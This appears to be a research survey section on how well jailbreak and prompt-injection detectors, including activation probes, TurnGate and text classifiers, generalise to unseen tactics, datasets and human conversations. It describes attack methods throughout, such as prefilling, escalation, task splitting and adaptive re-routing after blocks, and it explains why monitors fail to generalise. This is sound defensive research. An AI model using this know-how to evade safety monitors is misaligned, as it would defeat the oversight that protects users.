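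*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) trained probes on some templates for prefilling attacks and tested them on others, but a note in the paper's second version states that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's own reply so that the model continues from a point where it has already agreed. The template test results, including the claim that success on unfamiliar templates depended on the layer, should therefore not guide the design of a probe.

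Kirch and colleagues trained probes on one layer and applied them to another, and found that small neural networks transferred better than linear probes. They tested this on attack methods seen in training, where probe accuracy also rose slightly with depth. Neither result shows which layer is best for detecting a method left out of training.

In Husieva and Alvarez's data, harmful and benign conversations were easiest to separate in the middle and late layers. Those layers are a reasonable place to start, but most of that evidence concerns overall separability rather than detection of unseen tactics, so the final choice of layers still needs inner validation rounds that leave out a tactic.

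### Training on many tactics without holding one out

A detector can also do well on a large, varied test that contains no new tactics. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) trained a text classifier on 98,626 conversations. The classifier encodes each message separately, then uses a small second network to compare the messages and refer back to particular words. It does not use a target model's activations, so it is not a probe.

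Hu and colleagues tested the classifier on 14,038 conversations from many sources, an evaluation they describe as out of distribution. The classifier detected 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, which they used as a judge for comparison, detected 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

However, they did not deliberately hold out any strategy. The training attacks cover eight categories:

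| Strategy in training | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Framing and disguise, such as a persona or a fictional scenario | 24,392 |
| Escalating manipulation, which is harmful early and becomes more specific | 9,839 |
| Gradual escalation from a harmless topic | 4,986 |
| Persistence after a refusal | 4,657 |
| Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions | 2,095 |
| Prompt injection and other strategies | 1,214 |
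| One harmful turn inserted into a harmless conversation | 903 |
| A final request to rework harmless context into something harmful | 253 |

The test set uses largely the same strategies as the training set. It has 729 conversations with a sudden harmful turn and 469 that end by reworking harmless context. Most of the harmless test conversations also come from collections used in training, including UltraChat and WildChat.

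To prevent leakage, Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched a training conversation in full, in the first or last two turns, or in the first or last user message. These checks remove repeated text and some reused templates, but not new conversations from the same generator. The classifier may outperform Claude partly because it was trained on the same strategies and harmless collections that appear in the test data, while Claude had no such training for this task.

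The test set includes 111 conversations in which the user defines a code that replaces harmful words with other words. Such codes aren't on the list of training strategies, so these conversations may be an accidental hold-out. But Hu and colleagues report a combined score for all attacks, and these 111 make up only 1.9% of them, so the classifier could have missed every one and still reached 92.1% overall.

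The same data could support a real held-out test. Removing the 253 conversations that rework harmless context would barely shrink the training set. Removing the framing and disguise conversations would take away half of the attacks, so that fold would need the control for a smaller training set. It would also need a check for personas and fictional settings in the other categories.

### An attack pipeline the detector has not seen

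There is less evidence about new attackers. The most relevant study, *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), introduces a detector called TurnGate, a fine-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. TurnGate reads the text of the conversation, including the assistant's pending reply, and decides whether to block that reply. Like Hu and colleagues' classifier, it is not a probe.

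Shen and colleagues trained it on their Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations on chemistry and cybersecurity. An attack program called CKA produced the harmful ones. It breaks a forbidden goal into innocent-looking questions, tries several possible next questions on the target model, and backs up to take another route when the model refuses. A judge model marks the first turn at which the replies contain enough information to carry out the goal. CKA also gathered information for harmless goals in the same fields, so the dataset includes harmless conversations with the same style of questioning.

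TurnGate was trained on CKA attacks. When tested on CKA attacks with new starting requests, it stopped 82.3% of them at or before the marked turn, with about half of these blocks coming before that turn. It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but these conversations were built to resemble attacks.

Multi-Agent Jailbreak, another program for producing attacks, was left out of training. TurnGate lowered its success rate, but by less than for CKA attacks under the same limit on attempts. Shen and colleagues point out that the type of harm also differed from the one used in training. The smaller benefit could come from either change.

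Another of their experiments suggests how much the change of field alone could matter. They trained TurnGate on one field and tested it on the other, with CKA producing all the conversations. For comparison, they also trained a version on the test field and scored it on the same conversations.

| Tested on | Trained on | Attacks blocked in time | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
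| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 79.2% | 7.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 49.7% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 88.2% | 2.6% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 58.8% | 26.1% |

The generalisation gap is about 29 points in both directions. The share of attacks that got through more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, though Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate. The gap would probably be larger at equal false positive rates, because the versions trained on the other field also interrupted more harmless conversations.

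A change of subject can therefore make a probe perform much worse even when the attack program stays the same, so it is hard to draw conclusions about new pipelines from a test that changes both.

TurnGate was also tested on new target models and benchmarks. A version trained on conversations with GPT-5.2 lowered the success rate of CKA attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On harmful requests from three other benchmarks, it lowered attack success in 10 of 12 categories. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that didn't improve, which is surprising for a detector trained on cybersecurity. These tests only measure how often attacks succeed, so they don't show whether TurnGate interrupted harmless users more often.

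Even a familiar attack program is harder to stop when it can keep trying. When CKA could react to TurnGate's blocks and choose another route, its success rate rose from 26% of goals after one round of attempts to nearly 68% after five. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that TurnGate may have learned patterns in the simulated attacks, and recommend training with more varied attackers and human red teamers.

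### Which tests change the tactic and the attacker together?

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Tactic | Attacker | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues, one method left out | Changes | Wording comes with the method | Success rate of the attacks |
| Husieva and Alvarez, one framework to another | Changes | GPT-4o throughout | Rules for planning and retrying |
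| Sheta and colleagues, human attacks and Crescendo | Changes | People, then a language model | Conversation length |
| Shen and colleagues, new pipeline | Changes | New attack program | Type of harm |
| Shen and colleagues, new field | CKA throughout | CKA throughout | Subject of the conversation |

Husieva and Alvarez's comparison is the only test in the table that changes the tactic while keeping the attacker model the same, though each framework also has its own rules for handling refusals. Shen and colleagues' new pipeline and the comparison between human attacks and Crescendo both change the tactic and the attacker together. No test in the table changes only the attacker model.

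Such a test could start from Husieva and Alvarez's set-up, with another language model running Crescendo on the same harmful and benign goals. The new conversations would be scored twice, once with the direction computed from GPT-4o's conversations and once with a direction computed from the new model's own. If the GPT-4o direction did much worse, it would depend partly on how GPT-4o writes. The benign conversations are needed because the new model's style could raise or lower all the scores, which would change the false positive rate even if the AUROC stayed the same.

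## How much does accuracy fall when a whole dataset is held out?

Holding out a whole dataset changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy is harder to explain than when only the tactic changes. However, the test is closer to conditions in deployment. Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie*, first posted in February 2026, is the most detailed test of this kind. It covers jailbreaks, openly harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, nearly all of them single prompts rather than conversations.

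### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it with a similar one, which left 17 folds. In each fold, Fomin trained a logistic regression on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth. Machine learning researchers call this leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO. For dataset Dᵢ, the result is

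LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is the measure, such as accuracy or AUROC.

For comparison, Fomin ran five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts randomly into fifths and tests on each in turn. The gaps below compare accuracy on these random splits with accuracy on a held-out dataset, so they are not generalisation gaps in the strict sense.

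| Target model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the figures in that row must be slightly off.)

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly under the random split, and about one in 11 when a whole dataset was held out. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, did no better, with a held-out AUROC of 0.910. Fomin did not run the matching random split on it because of the cost. More complex probes did not help on Llama-3.1-8B either. A small neural network had a held-out AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression.

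Some of the gap could come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes. In a follow-up study, *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran the same protocol on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. On the seven datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts, their linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.814 when they scored each dataset separately and 0.796 when they pooled the scores. For a probe that weights tokens by attention, pooling lowered the average from 0.918 to 0.810. Pooling therefore seems to matter little for linear probes like Fomin's, but it can make other probes look much worse than they are.

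The follow-up is not independent evidence, since Fomin is an author of both studies and many of the datasets are the same.

### The spread between datasets

Six of Fomin's datasets come with an official test split, which allows a rough comparison for each one, though on different test prompts.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
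| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Prompt injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Prompt injections, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

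Deepset's official split has only 116 prompts, so its gap amounts to about three prompts. The difference between Jayavibhav and SafeGuard is far too large to be noise, since both tests use thousands of prompts.

A probe can be weak even if its accuracy barely falls when a dataset is held out. The probe did almost as well on Deepset without training on it, but it misclassified about one prompt in five in both cases.

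Results for the same dataset also varied widely between models. InjecAgent consists of short exchanges in which a user makes a harmless request, the assistant calls a tool, and the tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. With InjecAgent held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of these attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe detected 28.7% at a middle layer and 64.8% at the last layer. A good result on one target model therefore does not predict a good result on another, even with the same training data and type of probe.

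The choice of token and layer mattered almost as much. On LLMail, a collection of prompt injections written as emails, the last-layer probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 71% of the injections when it read the last token of the user's message and 29% when it read the final token of the prompt, just before the reply. On HarmBench, the first position gave 43% and the second gave 65%. On BIPIA, accuracy was 63.1% at the last layer but 7% to 14% at the layers between 19 and 25. No layer was best for all datasets. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin picked the layer that did best on the held-out data, so their true gaps may be a little larger than reported.

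Most of these figures use a threshold of 0.5, at which the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Stricter thresholds lowered detection sharply:

| Type of attack | Detected at 3.0% false positives | Detected at 0.4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 63.9% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 55.6% | 20.4% |
| Injections in emails, code or tables | 60.4% | 20.5% |
| Injections in tool output (InjecAgent) | 87.9% | 24.3% |
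| Password extraction | 54.1% | 11.5% |

Detection fell even further in the follow-up study. At a 1% false positive rate, David and colleagues' linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks under a random split, but an average of only 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. They reset the threshold for each dataset, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the difference. Detection ranged from 93.5% on SafeGuard to 0.5% on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figure is unreliable because about 99% of that dataset's 5,000 prompts are attacks, so the threshold was set on only about 50 harmless ones. But the probe also caught only 2.4% of attacks on BIPIA, which has several hundred harmless prompts for setting the threshold.

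### Why datasets with one class invite shortcuts

Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can label the prompts in these datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a secret password. A probe trained on part of Mosscap can classify the rest by that system prompt alone, but it can't learn to do this when Mosscap is held out.

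Harmless data has the same problem. The Enron emails are all harmless, so a probe trained on some of them can learn that office correspondence is safe. Without them, the emails left in the training data come largely from prompt injection datasets. Perhaps for this reason, the probe trained without the Enron emails flagged 17.4% of them.

Fomin looked at the mixed datasets separately to see whether one-class datasets account for the whole gap. Across five mixed datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower with the dataset held out than in cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. A probe can't get every label right in a mixed dataset just by recognising the dataset, so something else must contribute to the gap. For example, a probe trained on part of Jayavibhav can learn that dataset's labelling rule, which may differ from those of the other datasets. One-class datasets can still lower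 accuracy on the mixed ones, because they remain in the training data.

Fomin left BIPIA out of this calculation because 95% of its prompts are attacks. With BIPIA included, Fomin reports a gap of 41.1 points, but this does not fit the paper's main results. The probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA prompts correctly, so its accuracy there can have fallen by at most 36.9 points, which would make the gap across all six datasets about 21 points or less. The 41.1 and the 12.5 may both come from a different layer, so the 12.5 is best treated as a rough figure.

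The overall gap of 8.4 points is smaller than the gap on mixed datasets partly because it includes the harmless instructions in Dolly and OpenOrca, which are easy to classify. The probe classified at least 98% of them correctly even when it had not trained on those datasets, so they have almost no gap.

Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless. Holding out one dataset leaves its copies in the others, so the held-out false positive rates are probably a little too low. Fomin expects removing the copies to widen the gap.

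### Measuring how much a feature depends on one dataset

Fomin also tried to identify the shortcuts. The individual numbers in a raw activation are hard to interpret, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role play or email formatting. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero for a typical token.

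A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. If the weight collapses when a particular dataset leaves the training data, the feature owed its usefulness to that dataset. Fomin measures this with *coefficient retention*. For feature j, let wⱼ be the weight after training on all datasets, and wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ the weight after training without dataset i. Then

rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ / wⱼ over all datasets i

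Suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron, 2.1 without Mosscap and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. The ratios to the full probe's weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so the feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.03. One feature in the study had this retention when Fomin held out Jayavibhav. A negative retention means the weight changed sign, so a feature that had counted as evidence of an attack now counts as evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

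Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the classes would not have caught them.

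The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama-3.1-8B, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. It also rises with the number of features considered, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. The 28% is therefore a convenient middle value that isn't based on a natural boundary.

Low retention identifies features that depend on one dataset, but someone still has to look at each feature to find out why and whether it is a shortcut in the usual sense. For example, a feature that responds to attempts to trick the model into revealing a password would reflect a real sign of an attack. Its weight would probably still fall when Mosscap is removed, because Mosscap supplies most of the examples of this attack. Mosscap accounted for six of the 14 shortcut features. Weights can also fall because another feature with similar content takes over.

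### How easily a classifier can identify the dataset

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% of the time using raw activations from the last layer, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. A prompt's source is therefore easy to predict from the activations.

Even if a classifier can identify which dataset a prompt came from, this does not show that a misuse probe uses that information. Datasets differ in substance as well as style, so a classifier can tell password extraction from cooking questions by what the user wants. A more informative test would measure whether the classifier can still identify the dataset when the prompts all have the same kind of goal.

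Fomin tested how much the information that identifies the dataset overlaps with the information the attack probe uses. The 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset contained 9.2% of the attack probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. So the probe relied on these directions much more than expected by chance, but most of its weight was outside them.

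### Do the shortcuts cause the gap?

Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama-3.1-8B probe, and the average held-out AUROC on mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Deepset improved by 2.8 points and Jayavibhav got worse by 2.4. If accuracy fell simply because probes learn dataset shortcuts that fail on a new dataset, removing those features should have improved the held-out results.

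Fomin concludes that other features made up for the missing ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later make the stronger claim that the shortcuts do not account for the gap. The experiment better supports the weaker statement, because thousands of features remained and some may carry the same information about the dataset as the 14 that Fomin removed. The result rules out those 14 features as the main cause, but not the wider idea that probes rely on dataset identity.

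As a broader test, removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions therefore seem to carry some information about attacks as well as about the dataset.

This was one of seven fixes that Fomin tried, most of them standard methods for helping a classifier cope with new kinds of data.

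| Fix | Change in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that its internal features do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, using the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
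| Remove the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

The first fix was unstable. Across repeated runs, it raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on Mosscap by 9, and Fomin found no settings that were both better and stable. The tuning was limited, so other settings might do better. These changes are in accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but none of them comes close to the double-digit losses on individual datasets.

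Reweighting's failure is not surprising, because changing the weight of existing prompts does not add harmless examples to a dataset that contains only attacks, so the link between dataset and label remains. Changing what the probe reads has worked somewhat better in the same kind of test. When David and Fomin added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, held-out AUROC rose by up to about four points.

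### Holding out a whole category of attack

Leaving out one dataset can still leave very similar attacks in training. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of openly harmful requests, and when Fomin held out one, the probe trained on the other. In a separate test, Fomin held out all the datasets in a category at once.

| Category held out | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
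|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, accuracy was 2.6 points lower and AUROC 2.8 points lower than when single datasets were held out. Most of the drop came from harmful requests, where accuracy fell by 26.5 points. The two datasets in that category lie close together in the model's activations, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other.

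The drops of about one point for jailbreaks and indirect injections are too small to interpret. The figures in the first column differ by up to six points from the study's main results, probably because of a difference in set-up. Detection on LLMail improved by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were removed from the training data along with LLMail. More training data from the same category can therefore make detection worse if its attacks look different enough from the ones being tested.

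Detection can differ widely between datasets in the same category. With single datasets held out, detection was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, although both contain harmful requests. Detection on WildJailbreak and Yanismiraoui, both collections of jailbreaks, differed by 23 percentage points. Fomin found more variation within categories than between them, and gave this as a reason to hold out single datasets. The fall on harmful requests is a reason to hold out categories as well.

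### From single prompts to conversations

The procedure applies directly to conversations, with a source held out instead of a dataset. Data with only one class may be a bigger problem for conversations, since SafeDialBench and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks both contain only attacks.

The size of the gap cannot be assumed to carry over from single prompts to conversations. David and Fomin say it is a conjecture that their held-out results extend to multi-turn input, and the same applies to Fomin's results. A conversation gives a probe more evidence than a single prompt, which might narrow the gap, but it also gives the probe more shortcuts to learn, which might widen it. A leave-one-source-out test on conversations also has far fewer sources. Removing one of 17 datasets leaves a varied training set, but removing one of three may take away most of the attacks.

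The datasets also differ in what their labels mean. The attacks in InjecAgent, BIPIA and LLMail are prompt injections, so the user may not want anything harmful. A probe that detected the user's intent perfectly would classify these prompts as harmless and be marked wrong. Scores on these datasets, high or low, are therefore weak evidence about multi-turn misuse. HarmBench is more relevant because its requests are the goals behind many multi-turn attacks. When HarmBench was held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B missed 57% of these requests, even though the user made them openly.

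The best evidence on harmless conversations comes from two of the datasets that David and colleagues added. xLAM contains harmless requests that call for a tool, and APIGen-MT contains harmless multi-turn conversations in which an assistant uses tools. The table shows how five types of probe on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B performed on each dataset when it was held out of training.

| Probe | InjecAgent attacks detected | Harmless xLAM prompts flagged | Harmless APIGen-MT conversations flagged |
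|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 100.0% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 90.2% | 77.8% | 99.9% |
| Neural network, mean over all tokens | 35.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Attention over all tokens | 56.1% | 0.5% | 97.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | 6.6% | 0.1% | 97.1% |

When APIGen-MT was held out of training, all five probes flagged at least 97% of its harmless multi-turn conversations at a threshold of 0.5. David and colleagues attribute this to scores shifting on unfamiliar data, in which case a new threshold might help. But APIGen-MT contains no attacks, so this test can't show whether the probes would still score attacks higher than these conversations. Another possible cause is that most of the agent transcripts left in training were attacks from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, so the probes may have learned to treat the agent transcript format as a sign of an attack.

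Fomin's original benchmark had no dataset of harmless tool use, so the 98.9% detection on InjecAgent could come from a probe that flags any prompt with a tool call. The follow-up makes this somewhat less likely, since its linear probe was trained on xLAM and APIGen-MT as harmless data and still detected every InjecAgent attack. But the same type of probe flagged nearly all of APIGen-MT when that dataset was held out. A held-out test on conversations therefore needs to hold out each harmless dataset in turn, as well as each attack dataset.

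## Do probes trained on synthetic conversations work on human ones?

Labelled attacks are scarce, so developers usually have a language model write a probe's training conversations. Once deployed, the probe monitors conversations with people, which were not in its training data. In the worst result so far, a multi-turn misuse probe trained on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless human conversations. In one of the best, probes for a related property reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on mostly human text. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures and labels.

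### Measuring how far the activations move

The 99.1% comes from Kulkarni, who used three sources:

| Source | Who wrote the user's messages | Training conversations | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Qwen3-235B | 885 attacks, 240 harmless | 597 attacks, 200 harmless |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Ordinary users | 249 attacks, 951 harmless | 166 attacks, 634 harmless |
| SafeDialBench | Annotators | 300 attacks | 200 attacks |

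Qwen3-235B generated six kinds of attack, including gradual escalation, trust building and splitting a harmful instruction into fragments. It also generated harmless conversations on similar subjects, such as a consultant's advice on securing smart-home devices. Kulkarni kept only English conversations from LMSYS that had at least seven user messages.

The idea behind the probe is that an attacker who builds trust, changes direction and then escalates moves the model's activations further than an ordinary user does. Write vₜ for the activation after the user's message number t, and dₜ = ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ for the distance it has moved since the previous message. The probe takes vₜ and five further numbers:

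- the latest distance, dₜ;
- the cosine similarity between vₜ and vₜ₋₁;
- the total distance so far, Cₜ = d₂ + … + dₜ;
- the change in distance, dₜ − dₜ₋₁;
- the mean distance, Cₜ / (t − 1).

Suppose each message's activation had only two numbers, and that over three messages it moved from (1, 0) to (4, 4) to (4, 10). The distances between consecutive activations are 5 and 6. At the third message, the total distance is 11, the mean is 5.5, the change in distance is 1, and the cosine similarity between the second and third activations is about 0.92.

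On Gemma 3 27B, adding the five numbers raised detection on the synthetic test set from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% of harmless conversations flagged. In a comparison of all four target models, detection was 89–96% with 0.5–2.0% false positives. Kulkarni also states that detection was at least 97% for each of the six kinds of attack, which contradicts the overall figure of 93.8%. For Llama 3.1 70B, detection ranged from 86% for attacks that exploit tools to 99% for gradual escalation.

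Movement alone doesn't reliably separate attacks from harmless conversations. A classifier using only the five numbers, without the activation, detected 87–93% of attacks but also flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations. A threshold on total distance caught 99–100% of attacks and flagged 29–62% of harmless conversations.

The total distance also grows with every message, like the path lengths in the PsychoPass study. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs after finding that detection was 1.2 points higher without it. But the probe can still compute the turn number, because the total distance divided by the mean distance is t − 1 at turn t. In the example, 11 / 5.5 = 2, so this is the third message. The turn number is a useful clue in the synthetic data, where the first openly harmful turn comes on average 81% of the way through an attack.

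Kulkarni argues that the probe relies on movement rather than content, because removing the 1,000 most important of a sparse autoencoder's 65,536 content features lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. However, the remaining features may carry much of the same information, which may also have been true when Fomin removed shortcut features. The high false positive rate without activations suggests that the probe does need content.

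The probe flagged some attacks before the first openly harmful message. It did so in 22–26% of the attacks in the original test set, which averaged 1.9 steering messages, and in 66–83% of 329 new conversations, which averaged 6.7. The extra messages could explain most of the increase, since each one gives the probe another chance to fire. If each steering message had an independent 14% chance of triggering the probe, the probe would flag about 25% of attacks early with 1.9 steering messages and about 64% with 6.7.

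Kulkarni also simulated an attacker who tries to hide the movement by shifting the activations of each harmful turn back towards those of the previous turn. Detection stayed above 50% until the shift removed 80–90% of the movement. But a real attacker can only choose words, not edit activations directly, so the simulation doesn't show how hard the probe is to evade in practice.

In these synthetic results, the training and test data contain the same six kinds of attack, and Qwen3-235B wrote both. Kulkarni lists "novel-category evaluation" as one of the study's advances over earlier work, but the study tests the probe on new kinds of attack only by leaving out a whole source, which also changes the writer.

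### Nearly every harmless human conversation flagged

When Kulkarni trained the probe only on the synthetic conversations, it flagged 99.1% of harmless LMSYS conversations. This figure is higher than the error rate on individual messages because a single turn scoring above 0.5 flags the whole conversation. If errors were independent, a probe that wrongly flagged 49% of messages would flag 99.1% of seven-message conversations, though a 49% error rate on harmless messages would still make the probe useless.

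Raising the threshold would probably not have been enough. Adding human conversations to the training data also made the probe much better at ranking LMSYS attacks above harmless turns, so the synthetic-only probe's scores were poorly ordered as well as too high.

According to Kulkarni, the probe's false positive rate fell from 99% to below 1% when real conversations made up just a quarter of the training data. That figure means little without the matching detection rate, because a probe that flags almost nothing also has few false positives.

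### Leaving out each source in turn

Kulkarni then trained on two of the three sources and tested on the third. The ranges cover the four target models.

| Source left out of training | Attacks detected in that source | Harmless conversations flagged in that source |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | No harmless conversations |
| None, tested on all three | 85–89% | 2–4% |

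Without the synthetic data, the probe's only harmless training examples came from LMSYS. It was then tested on Qwen's harmless conversations about hacking and security, which were designed to resemble attacks. This mismatch may explain many of the false positives. The ranges don't show which detection rate belongs to which false positive rate. For example, a probe with 55% detection would have learned something useful if its false positive rate were 12%, but would be close to guessing if it were 48%.

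When trained without LMSYS, the probe flagged every conversation, so its 100% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless conversations. Leaving out LMSYS removed 951 of the 1,191 harmless training conversations, leaving 240, all written by Qwen, alongside 1,185 attacks. This fold therefore changed both the source and the balance between the classes. A fairer test would keep that balance fixed, for example by having Qwen write more harmless conversations.

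The probe detected 99.5–100% of SafeDialBench's attacks when SafeDialBench was in the training data and none when it was left out, although the remaining data still had 1,134 attacks from the other two sources. Kulkarni attributes this generalisation gap of about 100 percentage points to attack strategies that the other sources lack, but the probe could also have learned to recognise the benchmark's style.

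A probe could distinguish many attacks from harmless conversations by their source, without using the user's intent. In the training data, 79% of the synthetic conversations are attacks, while 79% of the LMSYS conversations are harmless. On the combined test set, a rule that flagged every synthetic or SafeDialBench conversation and passed every LMSYS conversation would detect 797 of 963 attacks (83%) and flag 200 of 834 harmless conversations (24%).

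Such a shortcut would also fit the two most extreme rows. If all the harmless examples in the probe's training data came from Qwen, it might flag any human chat. If most human chats in training were harmless, it might not flag the SafeDialBench conversations, because people wrote their user messages. But the full probe can't be relying on source alone, because the source rule would flag every harmless synthetic conversation and the probe flagged at most 2% of them.

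### How well does the three-source probe detect human attacks?

With all three sources in training, the best result was on Qwen 2.5 32B, with 89.4% of attacks detected and 2.4% of harmless conversations flagged. Only 166 of the 963 test attacks came from LMSYS, so the overall detection rate mostly reflects the other two sources. The results on LMSYS alone were much weaker:

| Target model | LMSYS attacks detected | Harmless LMSYS conversations flagged |
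|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.3% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 56.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 4.9% |

The overall false positive rate Kulkarni reports for Qwen, 2.4%, seems too low. The probe flagged 2.0% of 200 harmless synthetic conversations and 5.4% of 634 harmless LMSYS conversations, which is 4.6% of the total. The same calculation also gives higher rates than Kulkarni reports for the other three models. The results for each source may come from a slightly different version of the probe.

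In LMSYS conversations with more than 20 turns, the detection rate was only 31–42% and the false positive rate was 0–2.9%, both lower than in shorter conversations. This was unexpected, because more turns should normally lead to more flags. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless conversations also accumulate a lot of movement, which makes the movement in attacks less distinctive. The models also processed at most 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off part of the longest conversations.

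The labels may explain some of the missed attacks. An LMSYS turn counts as an attack if OpenAI's moderation system flagged that message, so the label reflects a single message rather than a goal pursued over several. This may label a violent line in a harmless story as an attack and leave out a polite question that completes a harmful plan. The first flagged message also comes about 25% of the way through an LMSYS conversation, compared with 81% in the synthetic attacks. A probe that learned to associate harm with late turns could miss these earlier attacks.

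The synthetic labels are better suited to multi-turn misuse because they include the steering phase. Kulkarni checked them on 50 conversations by having three language models label the turns independently. Agreement with the original labels was 0.66–0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed least on the steering turns. Whole-conversation labels raised detection only from 96–98% to 100%, and they made the probe flag more than half of the harmless conversations.

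### Text baselines and transfer between models

A classifier that used only word frequencies, trained on the same three sources, detected 95.1% of attacks but flagged 58.6% of harmless conversations. Adding movement measures computed from the text lowered these rates to 93.8% and 46.3%. The activation probe did much better at the thresholds tested. A full comparison would set the probe and the text classifier to the same false positive rate, because the text classifier might miss far fewer attacks than expected at a stricter threshold.

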